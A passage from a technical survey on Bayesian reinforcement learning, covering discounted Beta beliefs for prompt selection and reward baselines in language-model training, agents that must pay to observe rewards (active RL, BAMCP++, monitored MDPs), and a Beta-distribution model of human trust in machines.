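Language models need this second kind of discounting, because practice on one problem can improve the model's performance on others. Suppose the model gets all eight of its answers to a prompt wrong, so the belief about that prompt becomes Beta(1, 9). Under MoPPS, each later draw from this belief has a 0.4 percent chance of landing within 0.05 of the target, and that chance stays the same until MoPPS selects the prompt again. If every belief lost 10 percent of its evidence at each step, the chance would return to about 10 percent after 20 steps.

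Shen and colleagues discount every belief at every step. They also add estimated results for prompts outside the current batch. Before training, a weak and a strong reference model attempt every prompt. If the model in training performs midway between the two on the current batch, Shen and colleagues assume it would do so on the other prompts too. These estimates help most early in training, when there are few direct results, and become less reliable later.

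Similar drift occurs in people's trust and reliability, although the causes are different.

### A discounted belief as a baseline for rewards

A discounted belief can also improve what the model learns from its answers to a prompt. GRPO compares each answer's reward with the average for its group, but the average of eight answers is only a rough estimate of the true success rate, with a standard error of 0.18 when that rate is 0.5. *Discounted Beta-Bernoulli Reward Estimation for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Kim, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the group's average with the mean of a discounted Beta belief, which also draws on the model's earlier attempts at the same prompt. The method multiplies both of the belief's counts by λ and adds the new results. Unlike MoPPS, it doesn't pull the counts towards their starting values.

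The new estimate is a weighted average. If the old belief has mean μ and counts a and b, and the true rate is now p, then with N new answers

expected estimate = wμ + (1 − w)p

variance = (1 − w)² p(1 − p) / N

where w = λ(a+b) / [λ(a+b) + N]

A larger w means lower variance, but also more bias if p has moved away from μ.

For example, suppose λ = 0.5 and the model got two of eight answers right the first time it saw a prompt. The belief is then Beta(2.5, 6.5), with mean 0.28, and w is 0.36 for the next group. If the true rate has risen to 0.5, the expected estimate is 0.42, which is too low, but the estimate's root-mean-square error is 0.14, compared with 0.18 for the group average. If the true rate has risen to 0.8, the estimate's root-mean-square error is 0.21, compared with 0.14 for the group average.

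The belief also provides a training signal when a group's answers are all right or all wrong, where GRPO provides none. If the model gets all eight answers right the second time, the belief moves to Beta(9.25, 3.25), with mean 0.74. The answers score above the baseline, and each gets an advantage of about 0.59 instead of zero. If all eight were wrong, each would get a negative advantage.

Kim and colleagues tested the change with the same total number of answers for every method. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

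| Share of old evidence kept | 1.7B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO with group averages | 26.6% | 49.0% |
| λ = 0.25 | 29.0% | 50.4% |
| λ = 0.5 | 30.0% | 50.6% |
| λ = 0.75 | 29.3% | 51.3% |
| λ = 1 (no discounting) | 26.3% | 50.2% |

The best settings improved on GRPO by 3.43 points for the smaller model and 2.32 for the larger. On three benchmarks of other kinds of reasoning, the gains were 10.05 and 8.34 points. Kim and colleagues used benchmark results to choose λ for each model, which probably inflates these figures a little, but every setting beat GRPO for the 8B model.

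Without discounting, the smaller model did worse than plain GRPO, as one would expect if its success rates were changing quickly. Its rewards kept changing throughout training, while the larger model's rose early and then stayed fairly level, so the larger model could keep more of its old evidence.

Kim and colleagues also measured the estimation error directly. For a tenth of the prompts, they had the 1.7B model write 128 extra answers each, which gave a much more accurate success rate for comparison. The discounted belief had a lower error than the group average at most values of λ, though not at 0.95 or 1, and its error was lowest at λ = 0.4. At that value, its advantage lasted up to groups of 16 answers. With larger groups, the current answers are informative enough by themselves.

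This method doesn't explore, because it doesn't choose which prompts the model is trained on. Each prompt comes up once in every pass through the training data.

### A random draw, a mean or an expected usefulness

MoPPS uses a random draw from the belief, while *Hindsight-Anchored Policy Optimization* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2027) uses the mean to decide when the model needs help. If the mean is below a threshold, the method replaces the worst answer in the group with a correct solution from a stronger "teacher" model. A group of eight failures then contains one success, which gives the model something to learn from.

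This method resets its belief to Beta(1, 1) for every group of eight answers, so the mean after s correct answers is (1 + s)/10. With the default threshold of 0.15, a group with no correct answers has a mean of 0.1 and gets help, while a group with one has a mean of 0.2 and does not. A group therefore gets help only when all eight answers are wrong, and the Beta distribution adds only a convenient way to set the threshold to what the count of correct answers already provides.

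Wu and colleagues call the mean "a control signal rather than an exploration device". A random draw would only add noise, because the model has already answered the prompt and there is no untried option to learn about. In an experiment with a 3B model, adding a teacher solution to every group lowered average accuracy from 24.9 to 23.8 percent, while adding one only to failed groups raised it to 28.9 percent. Each figure comes from a single run. Wu and colleagues treat differences of about a point on one benchmark as noise, and the gain from helping only failed groups is well above that.

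ThinkPrior selects prompts by their expected usefulness, which is the chance of a mixed group averaged over the whole belief. For groups of eight, this is

1 − [a(a+1)…(a+7) + b(b+1)…(b+7)] / [(a+b)(a+b+1)…(a+b+7)]

At each step, it runs the prompts with the highest scores. The table compares this score with the chance that a MoPPS draw is near the target.

| Belief | Mean | Chance of a draw within 0.05 of 0.5 | Expected usefulness |
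|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(2, 2) | 0.5 | 15% | 0.89 |
| Beta(20, 20) | 0.5 | 47% | 0.99 |
| Beta(1, 4) | 0.2 | 5% | 0.66 |
| Beta(20, 80) | 0.2 | under 0.001% | 0.82 |

When two prompts have the same mean, ThinkPrior always favors the one with the narrower belief. A wider belief puts more probability on rates near 0 and 1, where mixed groups are rare, so the average chance of a mixed group is lower. MoPPS also tends to favor the prompt with the narrower belief when both means are at the target. But when both means are 0.2, MoPPS sometimes selects the prompt with the wider belief, because its true rate could be near 0.5, and almost never selects the other.

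ThinkPrior is right if only the next batch matters. A prompt that the model solves 20 percent of the time gives a mixed group 83 percent of the time, so MoPPS passes over a good training prompt. But ThinkPrior's score does not count what a result would show about which prompts to use later. It chooses greedily, using the chance of a mixed group in place of the success rate.

### When a method that doesn't explore gets stuck

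Sha and colleagues recognize the danger that a wrong estimate may go uncorrected, because ThinkPrior updates its estimates only for the prompts it selects. The danger is greater because the starting beliefs come from a smaller model's answers. If every prompt started at Beta(1, 1), all prompts would have the same score, so ThinkPrior first has the smaller model answer each prompt 16 times. It gives these answers the weight of about four observations. If the smaller model solves 4 of 16, the prompt starts near Beta(1, 3).

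In the pool of 250 problems, 76 were useful for the larger model, with a chance of a mixed group above 80 percent. The smaller model's answers to 21 of these 76 were either all correct or all wrong, so ThinkPrior ranked them near the bottom. Random draws would hardly have helped, because a prompt that the smaller model always solved starts at about Beta(4, 0.001), and a draw from that belief lands near 0.5 about once in 40,000 times. The problem is that the starting belief is far too confident for evidence from a different model.

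Even so, ThinkPrior had tried 69 of the 76 useful prompts by step 30, including at least 14 of the 21 that it had ranked too low. Greedy choice does not keep picking the same prompts here because a prompt's score falls once the model has learned it and every answer in its groups is correct. Other prompts then rank higher.

ThinkPrior can be slow to move on from a prompt that the model has mastered, because it doesn't discount old results. Suppose that all prompts start at Beta(1, 1) and the model solves one of them in four of eight answers. That prompt then scores 0.96, while an untried one scores 0.78. If the model then masters the prompt, its score drops to 0.88 after one group of eight correct answers and to just under 0.78 after a second, so ThinkPrior moves on to an untried prompt only after 16 answers from which the model learned nothing.

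Sha and colleagues' experiments also suggest that exploration has little time to help in a short run. They trained a 7B model for 60 steps with eight prompts per step. During the first ten steps, 43 percent of MoPPS's groups had identical rewards, compared with 38 percent under random selection and 20 percent under ThinkPrior's scoring rule, which started from Beta(1, 1) as MoPPS did. The scoring rule could return at once to any prompt that had given a mixed group, while MoPPS kept drawing from beliefs that were still mostly flat. MoPPS had the higher final accuracy on a set of 500 test problems (56.1 against 52.8 percent), but with three runs per method, a gap of that size could be chance.

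Better starting beliefs reduced the waste further. In 16 runs of each method, basing the starting beliefs on the smaller model's answers cut the share of groups with identical rewards early in training by 55 percent compared with Beta(1, 1). When Sha and colleagues combined ThinkPrior with dynamic sampling, the larger model generated 10.6 percent fewer answers for the same accuracy. This saved about 875 answers per run, but the smaller model had to write 4,000 in advance. If all answers take the same compute, the savings would exceed the compute used in preparation after five runs on the same problems, or sooner if the smaller model's answers take less.

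Exploration can also take up too much of a batch. *LEEPS* (2026) keeps separate sets of prompts that have already proved useful and prompts that are uncertain, and divides each batch between them. A version that only explored could find uncertain prompts but could not steadily supply useful ones as the model changed.

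## When feedback has a price

MoPPS and ThinkPrior get the result of every prompt they run, because a program can check the answers at almost no cost. Other results have to come from people. To find out whether a reply solved a customer's problem, the company may have to pay a reviewer to read the conversation, or bother the customer with a question. Schulze and Evans give the example of a medical trial with two cheap treatments, where each evaluation by a doctor costs £5,000. After 200 patients, the difference between the treatments is tiny. At some point another evaluation isn't worth £5,000, but an ordinary bandit rule can't identify that point because it doesn't take the price into account.

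Active reinforcement learning adds the price. Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020), in *Active Reinforcement Learning*, which first appeared at a workshop in 2016, let the agent make two choices at every step: which action to take, and whether to pay a query cost c to see the reward. The agent tries to maximize its total reward minus its total query costs. Rewards that it doesn't see still count. If the assistant sends a useless reply and nobody reviews it, the customer's problem remains unsolved and the assistant simply doesn't find out. In a bandit problem with n decisions, regret therefore includes the fees:

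Regret(n) = n × (best success rate) − (sum of the success rates of the methods chosen) + c × (number of queries)

In this model, the agent gets the answer to a query immediately, knows c in advance, and can query only the action it is taking. If c is zero, the agent should always query, and the problem is an ordinary bandit. If c is larger than anything the agent could gain from learning, it should never query and should rely on its starting beliefs. Deciding when to query is difficult when c is between these extremes.

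### Why Thompson sampling never pays for an answer

An agent with K options now has 2K choices, since it can take each option with or without a query. One could let Thompson sampling choose among all 2K. Krueger and colleagues argue that it cannot tell the agent when to query, and Schulze and Evans give the reason. Step by step, the argument runs as follows:

1. Thompson sampling draws one possible world from the posterior and plans as if that world were the true one.
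2. In a world that the agent takes as known, an answer cannot change any later decision.
3. Taking an option with a query therefore earns exactly what the same option earns without one, minus c.
4. The best plan for the drawn world contains no queries.
5. This is true of every world that the agent might draw, so it never queries, however wide its beliefs are.
6. Without queries, its beliefs about rewards never change, and the next decision starts from the same point.

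The problem starts in step 1. An answer is valuable because the agent doesn't know which world it is in, and planning for a single draw ignores that uncertainty. This does no harm when feedback is free, because the assistant uses method B if B is best in the draw, and automatically sees the result.

Optimistic rules fail in the same way. They replace each uncertain reward with a favorable value and then plan as if that value were known. Bayes-UCB, for example, would give method A the same upper quantile whether or not the system queries, and then subtract c if it does.

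An assistant that used Thompson sampling here would do worse than one that didn't try to learn. In the earlier example with A at Beta(7, 3) and B at Beta(2, 2), it would send 24 percent of requests to B forever and average a reward of 0.653 per request, compared with 0.70 for always using A.

Schulze and Evans point out that taking an action with a query is always worth c less than taking the same action without one. A learner that estimates the value of each action from experience therefore gradually learns to avoid every query, including the ones it needs.

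An agent may lose reward by taking an action that makes feedback available, rather than each time it looks. *Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) describes a corridor with a small coin at the near end and a large coin at the far end. The agent can see what a coin is worth only after pushing a button, which reduces its reward. An optimistic agent starts by assuming that both coins are equally valuable, so it walks to the nearer one without pushing the button. Because it doesn't see the coin's value, its estimate never falls, and it makes the same choice every time.

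### Possible ways around the argument

Krueger and colleagues say that a bandit agent should try an apparently worse option only if it also pays to see the result. One simple repair is therefore to run Thompson sampling and query whenever it picks an option other than the one with the highest mean. The assistant would then usually learn something from its exploration, but neither the price nor the number of remaining requests would affect how often it asked. Over 1,000 requests with success rates of 0.6 and 0.8, the Lai–Robbins bound gives about 66 uses of the worse method. If the assistant queried on each of those uses at a price of 5, it would pay 330 in total, while using the worse method for every request would lose only 200.

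The repair can also make the assistant pay for feedback that teaches it nothing. In the earlier example of one method known to work half the time and another at Beta(3, 2), the uncertain method has the higher mean, so the assistant never asks for feedback on it. It asks only about the known method, which it chooses 31 percent of the time. Its beliefs therefore never change, and at a price of 0.5 it pays an average of 0.16 per request for as long as it runs.

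A fixed budget works better. In *Confidence-Budget Matching for Sequential Budgeted Learning*, Efroni, Merlis and colleagues (2021) let the agent make up to B queries without penalty. For a bandit problem with a known horizon, they prove that the agent can make all B queries in the first B rounds without increasing its expected regret. It can therefore run an ordinary bandit algorithm until the budget is gone and then reuse what it has learned. With A options and T rounds, the worst-case regret is of order T√(A/B), so quadrupling the number of queries halves it.

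This removes the question of when to ask, but somebody still has to choose B, and that choice depends on what the answers are worth. Efroni and colleagues defend the budget by arguing that nobody has a clear way to convert a user's annoyance at being questioned into units of reward, and that a limit on questions avoids the conversion. That is a fair point when annoyance is the main concern, but it has less force when the concern is a reviewer's hourly wage.

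Spending the budget as early as possible also fails when the type of request is correlated with the budget. Suppose half of all requests are about billing and half about technical faults, and one new query becomes available with each billing request. An assistant that spends every query at once will learn only about billing. Efroni and colleagues show that regret is at least T/4 in a two-option example of this kind. They propose querying only when the confidence interval for the chosen option is wide compared with 1/√B. In a simple bandit problem, this reserves an equal share of the budget for each option. The rule uses uncertainty to decide whether to ask, but the budget sets the threshold.

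Thompson sampling needs no change when taking an action also provides the feedback. MoPPS gets the result whenever it runs a prompt, so it has no separate decision to make about asking. A query can also be the best action in a sampled world if it is useful in itself, as when the assistant passes a request to a colleague who may solve it. Thompson sampling will then sometimes choose to ask, but it counts only the value of the colleague's help, not the value of what the assistant would learn.

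### The value of information

The missing quantity is the value of information, the expected gain in later reward from deciding with an answer instead of without it. If N decisions remain and no further queries will follow, the value of one answer is

N × (expected highest mean after the answer − highest mean now)

Since an answer leaves each mean unchanged on average, it has value only if some possible result would change the choice for the better.

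In the earlier example, the known method has a success rate of 0.5, and the belief about the uncertain one is Beta(3, 2), with mean 0.6. Suppose a reviewer can test the uncertain method on old requests, so the assistant can get answers without using up new decisions. Without an answer, the assistant would use the uncertain method. A success raises the belief to Beta(4, 2), and the choice stays the same. A failure lowers it to Beta(3, 3), with mean 0.5, which only ties with the known method. Switching would not help after either result, so the value of one answer is exactly zero.

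Now suppose the assistant asks once, and asks again only if the first answer is a failure.

| Answers | Probability | Belief | Mean of the uncertain method | Reward per later decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 0.6 | Beta(4, 2) | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Failure, then success | 0.2 | Beta(4, 3) | 0.571 | 0.571 |
| Failure, then failure | 0.2 | Beta(3, 4) | 0.429 | 0.5, from the known method |

The average of the last column is 0.6143, which is 1/70 more than 0.6. The whole gain comes from the last row, where the assistant switches and earns 1/14 more per decision with probability 0.2. The plan takes 1 + 0.4 = 1.4 queries on average, which cost 0.7 in total at 0.5 each, so it breaks even at 0.7 × 70 = 49 later decisions. No other plan breaks even sooner. If the assistant had to use the method each time it queried it, as in the model of Krueger and colleagues, it would need 51 decisions in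 all, because it would make the first two while querying.

A system that counts only the value of the next answer would never ask here, even with a million decisions to come. Krueger and colleagues warn that such rules stop too soon, because one more result usually doesn't change which option looks best. The problem gets worse as the belief narrows. Under Beta(30, 20), which also has a mean of 0.6, the known method would become the better choice only after at least 11 failures.

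Answers can't be worth more than perfect knowledge. If the assistant learned the uncertain method's exact rate, it would gain an average of 0.044 per decision, or 0.48 over the 11 decisions left, so no answer would be worth a fee of 0.5.

The value of an answer also depends on the other options. If the assistant had a third method that it knew worked 95 percent of the time, it would have little reason to ask about the uncertain one. Krueger and colleagues note that, for this reason, no rule can score each option separately the way the Gittins index does when feedback is free.

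When queries differ in price, a system can rank them by value divided by cost. *QUIVER* (2026) uses this ratio to choose between kinds of preference query, and suggests that more expensive, more informative queries could save money late in the training of a language model, when the remaining answers are all good and hard to tell apart. Dividing by cost doesn't correct the errors of a calculation that looks only one answer ahead, because a query whose calculated value is zero still has a ratio of zero.

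### Asking first and then stopping for good

In a bandit problem with fixed success rates and a constant price, the best policy queries for some number of rounds and then never again. Suppose the assistant skips a query in one round and pays for one in a later round. If it swaps the two rounds, it pays the same fee but has the answer before it makes the choice without a query. It can still make the same choice, so it does no worse and may do better. In Krueger and colleagues' version of the argument, an agent that doesn't query keeps the same belief but has one fewer decision in which to use an answer, so if asking wasn't worthwhile before, it won't be now. *The Price of Knowledge* (Schur, Lago and Fiez, 2026) extends the result to costs that differ between actions.

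The swap assumes that an early answer is as good as a late one. If the success rates drift, old answers lose their value and the assistant may have to start asking again.

Paid feedback also makes close decisions much more expensive. It takes about 1/Δ² results to tell apart two success rates that differ by Δ. When feedback is free, each use of the worse option costs only Δ, so learning which one is better costs about

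Δ × 1/Δ² = 1/Δ

An agent that never learns loses up to nΔ over n decisions. The worst gap is the one at which this loss equals the loss from learning, Δ = 1/√n, and it gives regret of order n^(1/2).

When each result costs c, a smaller gap no longer makes each observation cheaper. Learning costs about c/Δ², which equals nΔ when Δ = (c/n)^(1/3). The regret is then of order

c^(1/3) × n^(2/3)

For a million decisions and a price of 1, the regret is 10,000 instead of 1,000, leaving out constant factors. The regret per decision still shrinks towards zero, but more slowly. In *Bandits with Costly Reward Observations*, Tucker, Biddulph and colleagues (2023) proved that no algorithm can improve on this order of growth in the worst case and gave one that matches it.

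The fixed-budget bound leads to the same result. For a given number of options, the budget B that minimizes T√(A/B) + cB is of order (T/c)^(2/3), and the total is of order c^(1/3) T^(2/3). Eight times as many decisions therefore justify about four times as many queries.

Buying results for options that the agent isn't using doesn't help much. *Linear contextual bandits with paid observations* (Baudry, Boyer and Rebeschini, 2025) studies agents that can buy the result of any option in any round. If the rewards can change arbitrarily over time, regret over T rounds still grows as T^(2/3), because the agent must keep buying information. If the rewards stay stable and one option is clearly best for each kind of request, regret can grow only logarithmically, because the agent soon becomes confident and rarely needs to pay. The paper's algorithms achieve both rates without advance information about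 which case applies.

### Rewards that need no query

In an MDP, some rewards are not worth asking about at any price, because knowing them would not change any decision. Every game of chess starts from the same board, so a reward for that position would add the same amount to every policy's return. Likewise, if the assistant opens every conversation with the same greeting, it gains nothing by paying to learn how customers rate the greeting, even if it is very uncertain about the rating and an answer would greatly narrow its belief.

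Schulze and Evans illustrate this with two small MDPs. In Late Fork, the agent has only one action at each step until the last, where it chooses between two, so it should query only at that last step. In Early Fork, the agent makes its only choice at the start, and every later reward depends on that choice, so all of those rewards are worth asking about. An agent that queries each action a fixed number of times would treat the two cases alike.

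The agent often doesn't need feedback to find out which states are unavoidable, because it sees where its actions lead whether or not it sees the rewards. Krueger and colleagues note that the agent may do best to learn the transitions first and ask about rewards afterwards.

They tested a rule that queries the reward for an action in a given state up to

k × (episodes remaining) × (value of knowing the reward) / c

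times, where k is a setting for how readily the agent asks. In an environment where most states were unavoidable, agents using this rule did better than those that ignored the difference. In a chain of ten states with a reward only at the end, they earned more reward but queried so much that they did worse overall than agents that simulated different numbers of queries in advance. The setting k = 1, which the experiments used, may explain part of this. It allows the agent to spend as much on a reward as perfect knowledge of it would be worth, so an agent that spent the full amount could not come out ahead.

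*Which Rewards Matter?* (Chaudhari, Thomas and colleagues, 2025) looked at the same question for data that an agent has already collected. A person can label the rewards in only some of the states, and the learning algorithm sets the rest to zero. The most useful labels kept the agent on the best path or helped it return after a mistake. For example, an assistant that had labels only for smooth conversations would not learn how to respond to an angry customer. Searching every possible set of states for the best one is impractical, but repeatedly adding the state that most improved the policy came close in many cases. That method needs a separate way to measure each trial policy's performance, which may itself take considerable resources.

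### The mind-changing cost rule

Since nobody could compute the value of information exactly for problems of realistic size, Krueger and colleagues proposed an approximation in 2016. Their mind-changing cost rule compares the price of changing the agent's mind with what a change might be worth. Before each decision, the agent does the following:

1. It estimates m, the number of queries in a row that would bring the second-best option's mean level with the best one's.
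2. It estimates the regret it should expect if it used the current best option for all remaining decisions.
3. If c × m is less than α times that regret, it lets a standard bandit algorithm pick an option and pays to see the result. The setting α controls how readily it asks.
4. Otherwise, it commits to the current best option and never queries again.

The estimate of m for an option with T results so far, whose mean is Δ below the best, is

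m = 2 × [(T + 1) × Δ]², rounded up

The square appears because successes and failures move a mean up and down like a random walk, which takes about d² steps to travel a distance d. With a gap of 0.2, m is 1 after two results and 36 after 20.

This rule accounts for answers beyond the next one, but its estimate is rough. With A at Beta(7, 3) after eight results and B at Beta(2, 2) after two, m is 1, and committing to A has an expected regret of 0.035 per request. If c is 0.5 and α is 1, the assistant would keep asking for feedback as long as at least 15 requests remained. But it would take at least three answers to make B look better than A, and with 15 requests left even perfect knowledge would be worth only 0.52.

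In tests with 10,000 decisions and query costs of 2 and 50, the rule never quite beat its best competitor, but it did reasonably well at both costs. Two competitors ignored the query cost and sometimes did badly as a result. On a problem with six options, the rule also did slightly better than stopping after a preset number of queries. Its results depended less on Krueger and colleagues' choice of α than the other method's results did on the choice of stopping time.

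### BAMCP++

In 2018, Schulze and Evans took a more exact approach by treating active reinforcement learning as a Bayes-adaptive MDP, whose state includes the agent's belief. A planner for this problem avoids the Thompson sampling trap because it can consider how a query would change the belief and include the value of the better decisions that result. They first tried BAMCP, the simulation method described earlier, but it rarely asked for feedback.

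The cause was circular. BAMCP stores detailed results only for the first part of each simulated future, and a simple learner chooses the actions after that. This learner learned only from rewards that the agent had already paid to see, so it could learn more only if the agent made more queries. But the agent made a query only if its simulations showed a benefit, and they showed little because the learner did not learn from simulated answers. After ten successes in ten simulated tries of one option, it was just as likely to choose the other.

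BAMCP++ breaks the circle by letting the learner learn during the simulation. Before each real decision, it works as follows:

1. It draws one possible MDP from the current belief and makes a temporary copy of the learner.
2. It simulates a future in that MDP, choosing at each step both an action and whether to query.
3. After a simulated query, it subtracts c and trains the temporary learner on the reward.
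4. When it reaches the end of the stored tree, the temporary learner chooses the remaining actions without further queries.
5. It adds the total return to the averages for the choices it made on the way. It waits for several such runs from the same point before extending the tree, so that one unlucky run doesn't rule out a query.
6. After many simulations, the agent takes the action, with or without a query, that has the highest average.

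Schulze and Evans tested BAMCP and BAMCP++ on two options with success rates of 0.2 and 0.8, a query cost of 0.5 and a starting belief of Beta(0.5, 0.5) for each option. Both methods ran 200,000 simulations per decision. When the horizon was longer than about 15 decisions, BAMCP++ mostly came close to the return from always picking the better option, minus the cost of three queries. BAMCP did little better than choosing at random. At a horizon of 30, the best policy always queried in the first few steps, but BAMCP almost never did.

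BAMCP++ still asked too little over short horizons, including at 12 decisions. A single success raises an option from 0.5 to 0.75, and a single failure sends the agent to the other option, still at 0.5, so one answer gains an average of 0.125 per later decision. Over the remaining 11 decisions, the gain is 1.4, nearly three times the query cost. The simulations undervalued asking because a query helps only if the agent then uses the answer well, and most simulated futures included poor choices after the query. With 15 decisions, BAMCP++ still estimated a higher value for not asking, even after 100,000 simulations.

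They then compared BAMCP++ with two simpler methods on larger problems. One queried each action in each state the first N times it came up, and the other used a version of the mind-changing cost rule. The table gives average returns after subtracting query costs.

| Problem | BAMCP++ | First N times | Mind-changing cost rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 random MDPs | 60.2 | 55.7 | 48.5 |
| Late Fork, size 4, 30 episodes | 28.2 | 26.1 | 25.1 |
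| Late Fork, size 4, 50 episodes | 45.2 | 46.3 | 41.7 |
| Early Fork, size 5, 50 episodes | 32.9 | 42.9 | 39.3 |

The random MDPs had five states and three actions. BAMCP++ had an advantage there, since its starting beliefs matched the distribution that generated the problems. It earned more than the first-N method without querying more often, which suggests that it chose its queries better. On the fork problems, it did better than the first-N method with 30 episodes but worse with 50. The longest of these problems involved 250 steps, so the same number of simulations covered a much smaller part of the possible futures. The choice of problems helped the first-N method, because every reward was yes or no and the best action was rarely close to the next best. A single N would work less well if some rewards were much noisier than others.

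BAMCP++ has had limited use because it requires so much computation. Tucker and colleagues point out that it needs far more computation than their own bandit algorithms, and that its original bandit tests ran for at most 40 decisions.

### Rewards that the agent may not be able to see

Active reinforcement learning assumes that the agent can always see a reward if it pays. In practice, a reviewer may be unavailable or a sensor may be broken. *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) introduced a model that covers such cases, and much of the later work builds on it. A monitored MDP adds a second process, the monitor, to the ordinary environment. The monitor has its own states, actions and costs, and at each step it shows the agent either the true reward or nothing. The agent must maximize the true rewards, seen and unseen, minus the monitoring costs.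 Active reinforcement learning is the special case in which the monitor has an "ask" action that always works.

The corridor with the button is a monitored MDP. To solve such problems, Parisi and colleagues separate exploration from the agent's estimates of reward. At each step, the agent finds the state-action pair it has tried least often, counting monitoring as part of the action. If it has tried that pair too few times relative to the logarithm of elapsed time, it goes to that state and takes that action. Otherwise, it takes the action that looks best. It therefore eventually pushes the button, whatever it believes about the coins.

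In tests on several small environments, including versions where the agent could ask to see a reward for a penalty of 0.2, this method was the only one to find the best policy in the vast majority of runs. It guarantees that the agent will learn, but not that the learning is worth the penalty. The rule for when to explore does not include the penalty, and the agents kept asking to see rewards after they had found the best policy.

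If the agent can never see some rewards, asking more often won't help. Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, have the agent assume the worst about any reward it has never seen. This is safe, but it could discourage the agent from looking at rewards that it could see with more effort. Some episodes are therefore only for observing. In these, the agent looks for unseen rewards, guided by an upper bound on the chance that another attempt will reveal one. After n failed attempts, the bound is

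1 − e^(−β/n)

where β sets how cautious the agent is about giving up. With β = 3, the bound is 63 percent after three failures and 1 percent after 300.

The method beat the one from Parisi and colleagues on 43 of 48 test problems and matched it on the other five. Kazemipour and colleagues also proved the first limit on how many steps an agent in a monitored MDP needs before it acts nearly as well as its information allows. The limit is inversely proportional to the smallest nonzero chance of seeing a reward, so a reviewer who responds 5 percent of the time could make learning about 20 times slower than one who always responds. In a test with a 5 percent chance of seeing the reward, telling the agent in advance how the monitor worked cut the number of steps by 30 percent.

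The number of observing episodes follows a preset schedule, which Kazemipour and colleagues tuned by hand for each environment. They describe choosing when to stop observing as an optimal stopping problem and leave a better solution to future work.

In larger problems, the agent can sometimes predict a reward from similar cases instead of asking about it. Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2025), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, trained neural networks to control a simulated robot that waters eight plants. The robot earned 1 for watering a dry plant, lost 1 for overwatering and could see its reward at any step by giving up 0.2. An agent that learned to predict rewards from the ones it had seen soon stopped asking and still watered the plants well. An agent that treated unseen rewards as zero asked at every step, probably because watering a dry plant then seemed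 to earn 0.8 with monitoring and nothing without it, although the true reward for watering was 1 either way.

The successful agent didn't calculate the value of an answer either. It got its early answers by acting at random, which it did less often over time on a schedule that did not depend on the price. Prediction also brought a new risk, because the networks sometimes applied what they had learned to states where it was wrong. To reduce this risk, Mohammedalamen and Bowling train several reward models and choose a policy that does well under the most pessimistic of them, so the robot acts cautiously where the models disagree.

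## A Beta model of how far a person trusts a machine

In the work described so far, the system asks people about its rewards, but it may also need to know how far they trust it. A customer who has lost trust in the assistant may ignore a correct reply, and one who trusts it too much may act on a wrong one. Guo and Yang estimate a person's trust from the machine's successes and failures and from occasional reports by the person, so the system doesn't have to ask for a trust rating after every task.

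One reason the paper gives for using a Beta distribution is that it fits exploration and exploitation and could be useful in reinforcement learning. The paper mentions this in a single sentence and doesn't build a reinforcement learning method. Its model predicts trust but doesn't choose actions or decide when to ask people for feedback. The other reasons are that the distribution stays between 0 and 1, like the rating scale, and that a simple update reproduces three findings about how trust changes.

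### The update rule

In the model, a person's trust after each task follows Beta(a, b), and the predicted rating is the mean. The counts change as follows:

after a success: a ← a + w_s

after a failure: b ← b + w_f

The weights w_s and w_f replace the usual 1. They differ from person to person, and w_f is usually larger.

Suppose a person's trust starts at Beta(100, 50), with w_s = 20 and w_f = 50. Predicted trust is 0.67. A success raises it to 120/170, or 0.71. A failure instead lowers it to 100/200, or 0.50, a change about four times as large.

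*Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) calls the three findings continuity, negativity bias and stabilization. Continuity means that a person's trust at one moment depends on their trust the moment before. The model has this property because its counts carry over from task to task.

Negativity bias means that failures affect trust more than successes do. With these weights and a total count of 150, the larger w_f produces this effect only when trust is above 0.32. At Beta(30, 120), where trust is 0.2, a success adds 0.09 and a failure takes away 0.05.

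Stabilization means that trust settles as a person gains experience with the same machine. In the model, each result changes trust less as the counts grow. After 80 successes and 20 failures, the person in the example is at Beta(1700, 1050), and one more failure lowers trust by only 0.01.

If the machine succeeds with a constant probability r, trust settles at

r × w_s / [r × w_s + (1 − r) × w_f]

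With weights of 20 and 50, trust in a robot that is right 80 percent of the time settles at 16/26, or about 0.62, whatever the person's starting trust. With equal weights, it would settle at 0.8. To reach 0.8 with weights of 20 and 50, the robot would have to be right 91 percent of the time.

The distribution therefore describes the ratings that the person gives, not a rational observer's belief about the robot's reliability, which would end up near 0.8 after 80 successes in 100 tasks. Its width describes how far the ratings scatter around the prediction. If we start from Beta(2, 1) with weights of 0.4 and 1, we get the same predictions of 0.67, 0.71 and 0.50, but the initial standard deviation is 0.24 instead of 0.04. The width matters for deciding when to ask for a report, but the predicted ratings don't depend on it.

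### Fitting the model to a person

Each person has four numbers: the starting values of a and b, and the two weights. Guo and Yang estimate them in four steps:

1. For each earlier user, who reported their trust after every task, they find the four numbers that make those reports most probable.
2. They use the spread of these numbers across earlier users as the starting belief about a new user.
3. The new user reports their trust after every task in a short training session. The model then picks the four numbers that best fit both these reports and the starting belief.
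4. During the real work, the model updates a and b after every task, but refits the four numbers only when the user gives another report.

For example, if the model already has the right starting values of 100 and 50 and the robot fails its first task, a report of 0.5 points to a w_f of 50, while a report of 0.6 points to about 17. The starting belief keeps one odd report from changing the weight too much.

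Guo and Yang treat the four numbers as independent because they have few earlier users to learn from. The model therefore can't capture, for example, a tendency for people who start with high trust to react more strongly to failures.

### How well it predicts trust

Guo and Yang tested the model on ratings from 39 people in the drone experiment described earlier, in which the drones' threat detection was 70, 80 or 90 percent reliable. They treated each person in turn as the new user and the other 38 as earlier users. The model received the new user's first ten ratings and then one in every ten.

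The Beta model's root-mean-square error averaged 0.072 on the scale from 0 to 1. Two older models had errors of 0.101 (ARMAV, a time-series model) and 0.139 (Optimo, a Bayesian network). Both update their estimates of trust by a linear rule, so they don't capture how most people's ratings varied at first and then settled. Optimo was at some disadvantage in this comparison, because it normally also uses the person's behavior, such as when they step in. Guo and Yang removed that information so that all three models had the same inputs.

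The model did not fit everyone. Guo and Yang grouped people by the model's prediction error and by their average level of trust, and found three types. "Bayesian decision makers" changed their trust roughly as the model predicts, "oscillators" gave ratings that swung widely, and "disbelievers" kept their trust very low. Because prediction error helped define the groups, the first type consists largely of people the model fits, and its name is not evidence that they reason by Bayes' rule.

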